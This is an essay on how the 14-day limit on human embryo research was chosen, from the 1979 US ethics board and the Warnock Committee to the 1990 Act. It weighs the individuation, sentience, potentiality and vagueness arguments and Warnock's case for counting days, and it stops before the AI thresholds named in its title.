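# Justifying numerical limits on technology, from the 14-day embryo rule to AI thresholds

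## How the 14-day limit came to be chosen

The 14-day rule forbids scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American government board proposed the limit in 1979, a British committee recommended it in 1984, and the British Parliament made it law in 1990. Many other countries have since adopted some version of it. Much of the paperwork behind the British decision survives, so we can follow in some detail how people who disagreed about the morality of embryo research settled on a number.

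Both groups were advisory bodies, which governments appoint to study a question and recommend what to do. Ministers and legislators then decide. When members recommend a number for a law, they cannot just say what each of them thinks right, because they will not agree and the number has to get through a legislature and work in practice. Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the British committee, saw no use in recommending laws that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019, *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*).

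A numerical threshold is a stated number at which the legal treatment of an activity changes. The British Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), known as the Warnock Report, contains both of the main kinds. The 14-day rule is a prohibition limit, past which the activity is a crime. For frozen eggs and semen, the committee recommended a trigger, past which the activity may continue but extra duties apply. There would be a review every five years at which depositors could say whether they wanted storage to continue. The committee thought an absolute limit on storage unreasonable because a depositor might be a teenager about to undergo chemotherapy. A prohibition limit needs stronger reasons than a trigger because setting it too low stops work that may have been useful and harmless, whereas setting a trigger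 too low creates some extra paperwork.

The 14-day rule also combines an event with a measurement. The event is the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that forms about 14 to 15 days after fertilisation and marks the start of the body's head-to-tail axis. The streak is a marker, an observable event that people take to signal a morally relevant change, though whether it deserves that role is disputed. The count of days is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the embryo's stage of development. Embryos develop at different speeds, so the day count does not always match the stage. Warnock knew this and wanted the day count anyway. In a 2008 interview reproduced in the sociologist Sarah Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), Warnock explained that another scientist could always propose a different developmental point, or somebody could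 claim that a particular embryo was a late developer, whereas anyone can count days on a calendar.

A reason for a rule like the 14-day limit may show that there should be some limit, roughly where it should fall, why it should have one exact value rather than a nearby one, or why nobody should move it later. It is easy to treat a good reason for one of these as a reason for all of them, so it helps to ask which one a given reason supports.

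### The first three weeks of development

The candidate limits were all based on events in the embryo's first three weeks. The days given here are from the Warnock Report, except where noted.

At fertilisation, egg and sperm become a single cell that carries chromosomes from both parents. In the body this happens in the upper part of the fallopian tube, and the embryo then takes four or five days to travel down to the uterus. On the way it divides into two cells, then four, eight and sixteen, a process called cleavage. Each cell of a two-cell or four-cell embryo can still give rise to every tissue of the body. If the cells separate at the two-cell stage, each may become a separate embryo, which is one way identical twins arise. By about sixteen cells the embryo is a solid cluster called the morula. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) places this stage about three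 days after fertilisation.

Fluid then collects inside the cluster and turns it into a blastocyst, a hollow ball with a thicker patch in its wall called the inner cell mass. The future body develops only from the inner cell mass, while the rest of the wall forms the placenta and membranes. Implantation, in which the embryo embeds itself in the lining of the uterus, begins on the sixth day and finishes between the eleventh and the thirteenth. During implantation, a plate of cells called the embryonic disc forms within the inner cell mass.

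On day 14 or 15, cells gather at one end of the disc to form the primitive streak. Occasionally two streaks form on one disc, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can form. The neural groove, the first trace of a nervous system, appears by day 17. By day 22 or 23 it has deepened into the neural folds, which start to fuse into the forerunner of the spinal cord.

### The American proposal of 1979

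In the United States the question arose from a grant application. Federal regulations barred the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare from supporting research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilising of an egg outside the body, until an Ethics Advisory Board had advised on whether the research was ethically acceptable. Vanderbilt University applied to the department in 1977, and the Board agreed in May 1978 to review the application. Two months later Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England. In September the department's Secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Board to widen its review to the scientific, ethical, legal and social issues around IVF in general. The Board's thirteen members, seven of them physicians, held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions.

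In its *Report and Conclusions* (May 1979), the Ethics Advisory Board concluded that IVF research was "acceptable from an ethical standpoint". The Board explained that "acceptable" meant defensible but still open to legitimate dispute, rather than clearly right. It held that the embryo deserves profound respect, though not necessarily the full rights of a person. The Board also noted that many embryos die in ordinary reproduction, and cited a study that estimated losses of 18 per cent in the first week and a further 32 per cent in the second, with only 37 per cent of fertilised eggs ending in a live birth.

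The limit is one of the Board's five conditions on research in which the scientists do not intend to transfer the embryo to a woman. Nobody was to sustain such an embryo past the stage at which implantation is normally complete, which the Board gave in brackets as 14 days after fertilisation. The condition does not mention the primitive streak, and the Board offered no argument for the number when it discussed this conclusion. One view put before the Board comes fairly close to such an argument. The theologian Charles Curran held that truly human life is present two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation, and that growing embryos beyond this point raises insurmountable ethical problems. His view supports a limit around that time, but not on any particular day.

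The condition also did not restrict scientists' work at the time because, as the Ethics Advisory Board acknowledged elsewhere in its report, no laboratory could then grow a human embryo past the blastocyst stage. The Board's advice had little effect in the United States. The government later disbanded the Board, which blocked research on IVF and embryo development, according to a National Academies Press volume.

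### The Warnock Committee

The British government set up its committee in July 1982. It had sixteen members: Warnock, seven doctors and scientists, and eight people from other occupations, among them a theologian and two social workers. Besides embryo research, their brief covered surrogacy, artificial insemination, egg donation and the freezing of embryos.

The Warnock committee received submissions from nearly 300 organisations and specialists, and 695 letters and submissions from the public. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, studied 97 submissions from organisations that addressed embryo research and counted 33 in favour, 36 against, and 28 that were inconclusive or impossible to classify. The public's letters were much more one-sided. A tally that the committee's staff prepared for a meeting in November 1983, which Franklin found in the government's files, shows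 284 letters objecting to experiments on embryos and eight supporting IVF. According to an internal memo by the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, Warnock herself could see nothing wrong with experiments on embryos at any stage, but she recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off.

The members relied on one of their own, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, to teach them what happens in an embryo and when. The staff paper for the November meeting offered three possible cut-offs: five to six days, when implantation begins; eleven to twelve days, when it ends; and 14 days. It also warned that cut-off points tended to reflect how long laboratories could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them.

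The members spent the whole of that November day on embryo research but did not settle on a number until 8 December. According to the minutes quoted by Franklin, some members suggested 14 days because they felt scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. By day 14, an embryo in the body would have finished implanting, and the primitive streak would just have begun to form. The members agreed on the wording "Not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", together with a reference to the streak. This is very close to the American condition of four years earlier. By the time the report appeared, the streak had become the main argument for the limit and implantation a supporting point.

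The committee's published reasoning takes up only four paragraphs of the Warnock Report, 11.19 to 11.22. The committee first conceded that development is continuous and that no part of it is more important than another, because an embryo that misses any stage will develop no further. It concluded that there is no single biological stage beyond which an embryo should not be kept alive. In the next sentence it justified having a limit anyway: "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". This is a reason to set an exact limit but not a reason to choose 14 days, since a limit of exactly 10 or 20 days might have calmed people just as well.

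The committee then went through the limits that others had proposed in evidence.

| Proposed limit | Reason or stage | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Implantation begins | Some groups, which the committee did not name |
| About days 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians and others |
| Day 14 | None stated | British Medical Association |
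| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Days 22 to 23, less a few days | Neural tube begins to close | Holders of a "strictly utilitarian" view; no body named |
| Much later in pregnancy, date unknown | Nervous system begins to function | Holders of the same view |

The last two rows rest on the principle that the ethics of an experiment depends only on the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, an embryo that cannot feel pain does not count, and the limit should be set when pain first becomes possible. Nobody knew when the nervous system starts to function, so people who held this view could use its first visible beginnings instead and subtract a few days for safety. Only one named body asked for exactly 14 days, while the others that favoured an early limit wanted one tied to implantation.

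The committee gives its own argument in paragraph 11.22, roughly as follows. People object to research on embryos because each embryo is a potential human being. One reference point in human development is the appearance of the primitive streak, which most authorities place at about fifteen days and which marks the beginning of the embryo's individual development. A limit at that point also fits the views of those who favoured the end of implantation. It is therefore desirable to end research before the streak appears, and the committee recommends a limit of 14 days.

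The committee had just said that no stage matters more than another, so it called the streak "one reference point" rather than decisive. If one grants that the start of individual development matters, the argument gives a fair reason for stopping around the end of the second week, but a much weaker reason for choosing exactly 14 days. A limit of 12 or 13 days would also have come before day 15, and would have suited supporters of the implantation limit better, since by the committee's own embryology implantation is over by day 13. Elsewhere in the report the committee placed the streak on the fourteenth or fifteenth day, so a 14-day limit may leave no margin in some embryos. The main reasons for choosing 14 over nearby numbers seem to be that it is the last whole day before 15 and that a respected medical body had already asked for it. Warnock later granted most of this. Matthews and Gallego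 Marquez quote her writing in 2017 that the committee might have chosen a different number, though not a very different one.

The committee recommended making it a criminal offence to handle or experiment on a live embryo beyond the 14-day limit. Time an embryo spent frozen would not count towards the limit, and embryos used in research were not to be transferred to a woman.

### The dissents and the road to law

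Seven of the sixteen members put their names to dissents on embryo research, which the Warnock Report prints at the end.

Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker opposed all research on embryos. They thought science could not settle whether an embryo is a person, and argued instead from its potential. In the right environment, they said, an embryo will develop into something that everyone accepts as a person, whereas a sperm or an egg alone never will. They held it wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it. Clinics could freeze embryos left over from treatment or let them die, but nobody should experiment on them. They also predicted that pressure would erode any time limit, and noted that some people were already asking for more than 14 days.

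Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross had a narrower objection, to the creation of embryos for research. They accepted research on "spare" embryos left over from fertility treatment. But they thought that creating an embryo while allowing it no chance of implanting was inconsistent with the special status that the whole committee had agreed to give it.

Thirteen of the sixteen members accepted some research on embryos, and nine accepted the full recommendation. None of the seven dissenters proposed a different number of days. They disagreed with the majority about whether research should happen at all or which embryos scientists might use, and a day limit doesn't help answer either question.

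According to Hammond-Browning, the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in February 1985 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have outlawed research on embryos, but the bill never became law. In the meantime the Medical Research Council, which distributes government money for medical research, set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied the 14-day limit, and scientists kept to it. Hammond-Browning attributes Parliament's change of mood over the next five years to scientists presenting a united front while their religious opponents became more divided. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which received Royal Assent on 1 November 1990, put the 14-day limit into statute, allowed the creation of embryos for research, and set up an authority to license the work.

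Other countries also adopted the limit. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018) reports that almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research uses a version of it. Franklin counts more than a dozen countries that restrict research to the first 14 days, including India and China, and a 2025 review of *The 14 day rule and human embryo research* adds Spain and Denmark. According to Matthews and Gallego Marquez, some laws set the limit at 14 days, some at the appearance of the primitive streak and some at both. Italy banned embryo research outright, which some scholars read as a reaction to the British law. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (2022) records that a federal panel in the United States supported the limit in 1994. It never became federal law, but American scientists follow it as a guideline. For most of this time, researchers did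 not have to hold back to comply with the rule. They first reported growing human embryos for close to 14 days, and having to stop, in 2016.

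## Does anything of moral importance happen at day 14?

The Warnock committee's moral reason for its limit was that the primitive streak marks the start of the embryo's individual development. Philosophers have worked out that reason in far more detail than the committee did. Other people think moral importance depends on the ability to feel pain, or on the potential to become a person, and these criteria would put the limit at very different points.

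Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, recalled that many people, including some committee members, began by asking when life begins. Warnock thought this did not settle how to treat an embryo, because eggs and sperm are alive too, and being alive does not determine how any of them should be treated. Asking whether an embryo is a person is no more helpful. A birdwatcher can tell a yellow wagtail from a grey one by its features, but no list of features settles what is a person. Warnock argued that calling something a person means deciding that law or morality should treat it as one. The committee therefore asked directly how people ought to treat an embryo.

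Still, the reasons for any answer to that question usually include facts about embryos. Each argument about day 14 combines a biological claim with a moral one, and either may be false.

### The individuation argument

Individuation is the point at which an embryo is definitely one individual and can no longer become twins. The argument from individuation goes like this:

1. Only an individual can have full moral status, the status of an ordinary child or adult.
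2. An embryo that can still become twins is not yet one individual.
3. Embryos can become twins until about the time the primitive streak appears.
4. So no embryo has full moral status before about that time.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes only the earliest time at which full moral status could begin. An embryo might still lack that status on day 15, or for months afterwards. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* makes this point about the committee's own reasoning. The argument could justify allowing research before the primitive streak appears, but justifying a ban on research after that requires a further premise.

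Premise 3 relies on the standard account of identical twins, in which an early embryo splits and the timing of the split determines how much the twins share in the womb. *The Metaphysics of Identical Twins* gives the timetable. If the embryo splits between days five and eight, the twins share an outer membrane but have separate inner sacs. If it splits between days nine and thirteen, they also share an inner sac. A split on day 14 or later produces conjoined twins.

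On this account, twinning becomes gradually less likely and does not stop on a particular day. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, cite research suggesting that conjoined twins may, very rarely, arise as late as day 21. They also describe a rival account from Gonzalo Herranz, who questioned whether identical twins come from the splitting of an embryo at all and proposed that they form when the fertilised egg first divides. Blackshaw and Rodger say there is no definitive evidence for either account. If Herranz is right, premise 3 is wrong by nearly two weeks, and people who use twinning to justify the limit should want a much earlier one.

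Premise 2 faces a more serious objection, which is that something able to divide in two can still be one individual until it does. The novelist and law professor Alexander McCall Smith expressed the premise's intuitive appeal in 2004: while an embryo can still divide, nobody knows whether there will be one person or two, so nobody can say that a separate person is there. McMahan (2007), in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, quotes this argument and calls it mistaken, even though McMahan rejects the main objection to embryo research. That an amoeba can split in two is no reason to deny that it is one amoeba beforehand. *Sixteen Days?* (Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker, 2006) makes the same point with a stick, which is one stick until someone breaks it in two.

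Pruss (2009) reconstructs a closely related argument, that anything that can split lacks a definite identity and therefore lacks a right to life, and judges it unsound. Ramsay (2011), in *Twinning and Fusion as Arguments against the Moral Standing*, agrees about twinning but thinks fusion gives some reason to doubt the early embryo's moral standing. In fusion, which happens occasionally, two embryos merge and grow into one person with two sets of genes, called a chimera.

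Defenders of premise 2 might point to cases where an embryo does split. Suppose an embryo called Peter divides evenly into James and John. Peter cannot be both of them, and there is no more reason to think Peter is James than to think Peter is John, so Peter seems to have ceased to exist. Damschen and colleagues accept this and see no special difficulty in it. They add that twinning may work in other ways. A few cells might bud off, so that James was there from the start and John began some days later, or there might have been two embryos from the first division onwards. Ramsay argues that even an equal split need not count as the original's death, adapting Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which the halves of one person's brain go into two new bodies.

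McMahan seems right that twinning does cause trouble for people who believe both that each of us was once an embryo and that we mattered as much then as we do now. If Peter had the status of a child, then some pairs of twins may begin with a death that nobody notices or mourns. But that is a reason to doubt that Peter had full status, not that Peter was one embryo, so it doesn't support premise 2.

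Premise 1 is the most plausible of the three, since moral status has to belong to somebody, but it does little to support a ban. In *When Did I Begin?* (1990), the priest and philosopher Norman Ford notes that the primitive streak marks the formation of a definite individual in all placental mammals, including mice. Being an individual therefore can't be enough for full moral status. Anyone who wants to forbid research after the streak appears has to add that a *human* individual has full status from its first day, and many people who accept the 14-day rule would deny that.

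### When a human being begins

A better argument for the moral importance of the primitive streak starts from what an early embryo is like rather than what might happen to it. The best-known version is Ford's. Everyone agrees that fertilisation produces a new set of genes, but identical twins share their genes and are still two people. Ford therefore asks how far back one can trace the same living body.

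Ford concludes that a human individual cannot be traced back to the fertilised egg. When that cell divides, it splits its contents between two daughter cells of equal age and ceases to exist, as a dividing amoeba does. Each of the first four cells could still produce a whole human being. Scientists have combined single cells from three mouse embryos into one viable mouse, which cannot have begun as any one fertilised egg. In the solid cluster of about day three, a cell's future depends largely on whether it lies on the inside or the outside. Animal experiments suggest that even in the late blastocyst, nothing yet determines which cells will build the body. The Philosophers' Magazine compares the early cells, as Ford sees them, to marbles in a bag, the bag being the zona pellucida, a coat left over from the egg. Ford holds that one body exists only once the primitive streak gives it a head-to-tail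 plan.

Ford did not think this made research acceptable. He accepted the Catholic teaching that people should treat the embryo as a person from conception as long as there is reasonable doubt about whether it is one. He also said he would disapprove of destructive experiments even if he were certain the early embryo was not a person. So a philosopher can agree with the committee about the streak and still reject research both before and after it appears.

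Smith and Brogaard (2003), in *Sixteen Days*, reach a similar date with a list of twelve conditions. The first six define a substance in Aristotle's sense, a separate thing that lasts through change. It must, for example, have a complete outer boundary of its own and no gaps between its parts. Footballs meet these conditions too, so four more pick out living organisms, which have a protective covering, keep their internal processes within safe limits and repair themselves. The eleventh requires that the thing cannot divide on its own into two things of the same sort. The twelfth excludes hearts and other organs, which are parts of a larger organism. Smith and Brogaard then consider fourteen possible starting points.

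| Stage | Days after fertilisation | Smith and Brogaard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single cell | 0 | Ceases to exist when it divides |
| Loose cluster of cells | 0–3 | Many things, since the cells do not interact |
| Morula | 3 | Cells communicate, but the whole cannot restore its own stability |
| Early blastocyst | 4 | Nothing yet determines which inner cells will form the embryo |
| Implantation | 6–13 | Still cannot restore its own stability as a whole |
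| Gastrulation, when the streak appears and cells form layers | 14–16 | A human being begins |
| First nervous tissue | From 16 | Gradual, and its start coincides with the end of gastrulation |
| Brain stem | 40–43 | A change in one part, within a gradual process |
| End of first trimester | 98 | Coming to look human is gradual |
| Viability | About 130 | Depends on medical technology |
| Sentience | About 140 | A change in one part only |
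| Quickening | About 150 | A change in what the mother feels |
| Birth | 266 | A move from one environment to another |
| Self-consciousness | After birth | The individual already exists |

"Sixteen Days", by Barry Smith and Berit Brogaard, places the beginning of a human being at the very end of the sixteenth day and compares it to two drops of water becoming one. That would be two days too late to serve as a basis for the 14-day limit. The paper also warns that no ethical conclusion follows directly, because killing a human being is sometimes justified and because a human being might exist for a while before it has any rights.

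The eleventh condition is the weakest. Damschen and colleagues object that it begs the question, because it includes in its definition of a human being a property that human beings have only after gastrulation. A very young organism may be more flexible than an older one. Smith and Brogaard come close to granting this. They admit that the amoeba casts doubt on any attempt to settle the matter from twinning alone, and that one could choose to say that human beings, like amoebae, can divide.

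Damschen and colleagues also dispute the remaining biological claim, that the first cells don't work together. They cite research on mice suggesting that where the sperm enters the egg influences which cells later form the body and which form the placenta. If so, the cells coordinate from the start. They add that doctors can remove a cell for genetic testing without apparent harm, which suggests that the embryo can repair itself. They conclude that most human beings begin at fertilisation and some twins shortly afterwards. Lee (2006), in *The First Fourteen Days of Human Life*, also thinks the embryological evidence counts against both implantation and gastrulation as starting points. Smith and Brogaard mention the mouse research themselves in an endnote, where they accept that a human being may begin earlier than they say.

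Kingma's *Nine Months* (2018) argues that the same conditions imply that a new organism begins at birth. Smith and Brogaard hold that a fetus is inside its mother the way an astronaut is inside a spaceship, and is not part of her. Kingma replies that the umbilical cord joins the fetus to the placenta, where the tissues of fetus and mother grow into each other so thoroughly that no surface separates them. Smith and Brogaard say that a cat's tail becomes a separate thing only when it comes off the cat. By that standard, a fetus becomes a separate organism only when it is born. Kingma does not endorse the conditions and doesn't expect many people to accept the result. But philosophers have used essentially the same conditions to argue for day 0, day 16 and about day 266, so the conditions are a poor foundation for a legal limit.

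McMahan (1999), in *Cloning, killing, and identity*, argues that it is a mistake to look for the beginning of the organism, because we are not essentially organisms. He argues that beings like us begin around the seventh month of pregnancy. On his view, killing an embryo before then prevents someone from existing, which is different from killing someone. Even after that point, he thinks the objections to killing remain fairly weak until the new being's mental capacities have developed further. This view implies that nothing of great moral importance happens in the first month, including on day 14.

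### The ability to feel pain

The sentience argument does not depend on answers to these questions about identity. Sentience is the capacity to feel, especially pain. According to this argument, an experiment cannot wrong an embryo that cannot suffer, so scientists may use such an embryo in whatever way does most good for others. This reasoning was the basis for the latest of the limits put to the committee. Warnock attributed the view to Robert Edwards, who helped develop IVF.

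A limit based on sentience would fall much later than 14 days. Blackshaw and Rodger report that estimates of when a fetus might feel pain used to centre on 24 weeks, but that two researchers recently argued it might feel some kind of pain as early as 12 weeks. Smith and Brogaard put the beginnings of sentience at about 20 weeks. Even the cautious version put to the committee, which would set the limit at the first trace of a nervous system, leaves a safety margin of two months or more. The gap between 14 days and any plausible date for pain is one reason sentience comes up again in proposals for a 28-day limit.

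Warnock had two objections to treating pain as the test. One was that an experiment that destroys an embryo harms it, whether or not it feels anything. Anyone who denies this has to say that embryos do not count, and that claim would then justify the research whether or not embryos feel pain. The other objection was that if pain were all that mattered, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which Warnock thought nobody would find morally tolerable.

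The anaesthetic example is a good objection to the view that only actual pain matters, but it works less well against the view that a being matters once it has the *capacity* to feel. A patient under anaesthetic feels nothing but keeps that capacity, and a surgeon still may not do as he likes with the patient. By the same reasoning, an anaesthetic would not make it acceptable to experiment on a sentient fetus. Before the capacity develops, an embryo cannot feel pain, so a defender of this view has to accept that scientists may grow embryos for many weeks without anaesthetic. Many people would find that just as intolerable, but they would need to give a reason other than pain.

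Sentience alone also doesn't justify a ban. As *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* points out, a being's ability to feel pain makes it wrong to cause it suffering, but doesn't make all research on it wrong. The law allows experiments on sentient animals, under welfare rules. People who would forbid the same experiments on a human fetus must think something besides sentience matters.

### The potential to become a person

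The committee members who opposed all embryo research argued from potential. In outline:

1. A human embryo is a potential person.
2. A potential person deserves the same protection as an actual person.
3. So a human embryo deserves that protection from fertilisation onwards.

If the argument from potential is sound, the right limit is zero days, but Warnock was not persuaded. She wrote that calling an embryo a potential person means that it will or may become a person under certain conditions, chiefly that someone implants it in a womb. But an egg will also become a person under certain conditions. Both need something more, and Warnock saw no general duty to provide it. People lose eggs and sperm all the time without distress, and they are often unaware of very early miscarriages.

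The comparison with eggs is weaker than it first seems. An egg has to fuse with another cell, which turns it into something with a different set of chromosomes, while an embryo needs shelter and nourishment, as a newborn does. The dissenting members had already drawn this contrast. If the embryo is the same individual as the later person, it can *become* a person, whereas an egg can only help to produce one.

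That "if" raises the question of individuation again. If Ford is right that the fertilised egg ceases to exist when it divides, and that no lasting individual exists until the primitive streak appears, then an early embryo does resemble an egg, since it can give rise to a person without ever being the same individual as that person. Warnock's comparison depends on some view of this kind, but she did not argue for one.

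Her point about duty is stronger, because it bears on premise 2 and doesn't depend on any theory of identity. The potential to become something does not usually bring the rights that come with being it. A medical student is a potential doctor but may not prescribe drugs. Defenders of the embryo replied that research is worse than natural loss because scientists deliberately create these potential people and then destroy them. Warnock answered that the scientists had a good motive, to improve human life, and thought that the two sides could not be reconciled on this point.

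An embryo's potential also depends on its circumstances. Blackshaw and Rodger discuss Kingma's 2017 argument that a laboratory embryo has no potential to become a human being once it is too old to implant. On this view, the 14-day rule allows research while embryos have that potential and prohibits it after they lose it. Blackshaw and Rodger reply that the same reasoning could one day permit experiments on fetuses of 20 weeks or more. They add that the argument would fail for embryos of any age if artificial wombs became available.

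McMahan doubts that many people believe embryos have full moral status from fertilisation. Fertility clinics routinely create more embryos than they implant, and freeze the rest. McMahan asks us to imagine that a dictatorship falls and its laboratories hold thousands of frozen children aged three to five. Each could live if somebody spent nine months connected to the child, a burden about as great as pregnancy. Many people would feel that society had to find a way to share the burden, and some would volunteer. Yet hardly anyone volunteers to carry frozen embryos, even among people who campaign on their behalf. This is evidence about what people believe, and they could be wrong. But it suggests that someone who accepts IVF as clinics now practise it will have difficulty insisting on full status from fertilisation.

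### Warnock's own account and how much the arguments could show

A year after the report, Warnock described its moral basis quite differently. The case for allowing research was partly utilitarian, because the benefits had been great and would probably grow, but the decision to stop at 14 days was "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental". She thought morality would end if people tried to separate it from sentiment, so she did not mean this as an apology. The majority felt that an embryo before 14 days "did not count", so destroying it was not morally significant. Yet they also thought its humanity made it special enough that scientists should have to show their research was essential. These views are consistent only if "did not count" means that the embryo did not count as a baby does, which is close to how Warnock went on to explain it.

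The intuition also seems to be about embryos younger than the 14-day limit. Warnock described an embryo of two, four or sixteen cells, with only a remote connection to any future baby. Embryos reach sixteen cells on about day three, so someone could share Warnock's feeling about that stage and be much less sure about the second week.

Gradualism, the view that moral status grows as the embryo develops, may fit the committee's attitude better. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) lists it among the main positions in the current debate, and notes that the committee did not regard 14 days as the moment when an embryo suddenly acquires status. Gradualists have reason to want some limit, and to want stronger justification for research on older embryos, but if moral status rises smoothly, no particular day stands out as the place to set the limit.

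Of these arguments, only those based on individuation give a limit close to the legal one. If they were sound, and if every human individual had full moral status, they would support a limit around the end of the second week or the start of the third. They could not narrow the range much further, because Ford's date and Smith and Brogaard's differ by two days, late conjoined twinning makes the end of twinning uncertain by up to a week, and the primitive streak does not appear on the same day in every embryo. A sound argument from sentience would put the limit months later, and a sound argument from potential would rule out the research altogether. None of these arguments could show that the limit should be day 14 rather than day 13 or 15, even if all their premises were true.

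## Arbitrary lines and enforceable lines

Since no moral argument favours day 14 over day 13 or day 15, critics of the limit often call it arbitrary, and some add that an arbitrary rule must be irrational. People use the word for at least three complaints. One is that there is no good reason to draw any line, because embryos develop continuously and each experiment should be judged separately. Another is that there may be good reason for a line somewhere nearby, but none for putting it at exactly 14 days. Sometimes people mean that the number was chosen on a whim.

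The philosopher Dave Archard, in a contribution to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), compares the 14-day limit to a voting age. One person might object to having any voting age and want another test of who may vote. Another might accept a voting age but call 18 arbitrary because 17 would do just as well. A third might say that 18 is the wrong number because 17 would be better. The last two objections are incompatible, since 17 cannot be both just as good as 18 and better. So a critic who thinks the embryo limit should be 28 days is objecting that 14 is the wrong number, not that it is arbitrary.

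Warnock (2017) accepted part of the charge that the 14-day limit is arbitrary. She admitted that the number might have been slightly different, which amounts to granting that the committee had no decisive reason to prefer 14 to its neighbours. But she denied that the members "drew it out of a hat", because they understood that after about two weeks the embryo begins to develop faster towards a fetus with a spinal cord and a nervous system. She also argued that the law needs a fixed line, because a workable law can't vary from case to case. Her position partly supports two views recorded at a Nuffield Council on Bioethics workshop in December 2016, where one participant predicted that she would object to any suggestion that the rule was arbitrary, and the notes of the opening session say that many people think it arbitrary but necessary.

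Her concession does less damage than it may seem to. If several numbers are about equally good, it makes sense to pick one rather than go without a rule because none is best. But the days around 14 are not equally good for everyone. Warnock believed that scientists could discover a surprising amount with two or three more days, and people who object to the research have a reason to prefer each earlier day. The committee had no agreed way of weighing these considerations finely enough to choose between one day and the next.

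The foreword to the Warnock Report (Department of Health & Social Security) argues against having no line at all. It says the evidence showed that people disagreed about almost everything except that there should be some barriers. The committee thought this wish was no "mere whim or fancy", because a society without limits in matters of birth, death and the family would have no moral scruples. That seems a fair argument for having some limits, but it doesn't show that one of them should be a number of days. The committee also recommended a licensing system and a ban on placing human embryos in the wombs of other species, and those are barriers too.

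### The heap paradox

Part of the case comes from an old problem about vague words. The heap paradox, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, goes like this:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer also makes a heap.
3. So a single grain makes a heap.

Premise 2 seems hard to deny, because no single grain appears to make the difference, but anyone who accepts it can apply it 9,999 times and reach the absurd conclusion. The word "heap" is vague because there are borderline cases between clear heaps and clear non-heaps, with no visible boundary. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know. Others, including Kit Fine, think that nothing about the word or the sand fixes a boundary, and that people could make the word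 precise in many acceptable ways. A legislator needn't choose between these views, because more research on sand won't reveal where to draw the line under either of them.

A similar argument about embryos works in both directions. If an hour's difference in age never matters, and scientists may experiment on a one-day-old embryo, then they may also experiment on a newborn baby. By the same premise, if they may not experiment on a newborn baby, they may not experiment on a newly fertilised egg. Since the premise supports opposite conclusions, the fact that no hour seems special can't show that research is always acceptable, or that it never is.

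The primitive streak is vague as well. The Warnock Report described it as a "heaping-up of cells" at one end of the embryonic disc, but did not specify how many cells must gather to form a streak. So even people who agree that the limit should fall when the streak appears might disagree about whether a particular embryo has reached that point.

Lawmakers can reply that they are entitled to choose a point:

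1. Some cases clearly belong on one side of the line, and others clearly belong on the other.
2. In the zone between them, no fact that anyone could discover settles where a case belongs.
3. People need to know in advance which side of the line they are on.
4. Any point within the zone puts all the clear cases on the correct side.
5. So the law may choose any point within the zone, and it is no objection that it could have chosen another.

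The Irish Council for Bioethics, quoted in the Nuffield collection's background paper, similarly argued that no exact length of hair separates a clean-shaven man from a bearded one, but that we can still tell the two apart and make reasonable judgements about the stages between. An exact limit may therefore be legitimate even when no moral change occurs at that exact point. The argument gives no reason to prefer any particular point in the intermediate range, although a cautious legislator might choose one near the earlier end.

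One objection is that the edges of the zone are vague too. No single day marks where the unclear cases begin or end, so a legislator who sets a limit near an edge can't be sure it falls inside the zone. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It is a serious problem for theories of vagueness but a fairly small one for lawmakers, who can choose a point well inside the zone without knowing exactly where it begins.

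A more damaging objection is that people disagree about which cases are clear. Everyone agrees that one grain is not a heap and that ten thousand grains can be, but there is no such agreement about embryos. The three committee members who opposed all embryo research thought a ten-day-old embryo clearly should be protected, while someone who thinks only sentience matters would say that even a 20-day-old embryo clearly need not be. If the zone of unclear cases has to include every day that somebody regards as unclear, it runs from fertilisation to late pregnancy, and the argument would justify a limit of 100 days as easily as one of 14. If it includes only the days around the appearance of the streak, defenders of the limit must first persuade people that the streak matters, or give them a reason to accept the limit anyway.

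### Warnock's case for counting days

Warnock's most confident argument for a limit set in days was about what might be called regulatability, meaning how far people can understand a limit, measure whether somebody has crossed it, inspect for breaches and enforce it.

The committee considered enforcement in its other work too. Warnock recalled in 1985 that the committee decided against recommending a ban on artificial insemination by donor partly because women can do this at home. Either the ban would have been impossible to enforce, or the police would have had to search people's houses for evidence. Embryo research takes place in a small number of laboratories, which a government can license and visit, so a limit there was at least possible to enforce. The remaining question was what kind of limit an inspector could check.

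Warnock preferred a limit set in days to one set by stage of development. If the law named a stage, scientists could plead that an embryo was a late developer, and she pointed out in 2017 that someone with considerable expertise would then have to investigate each case. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, "and everyone can keep and examine records."

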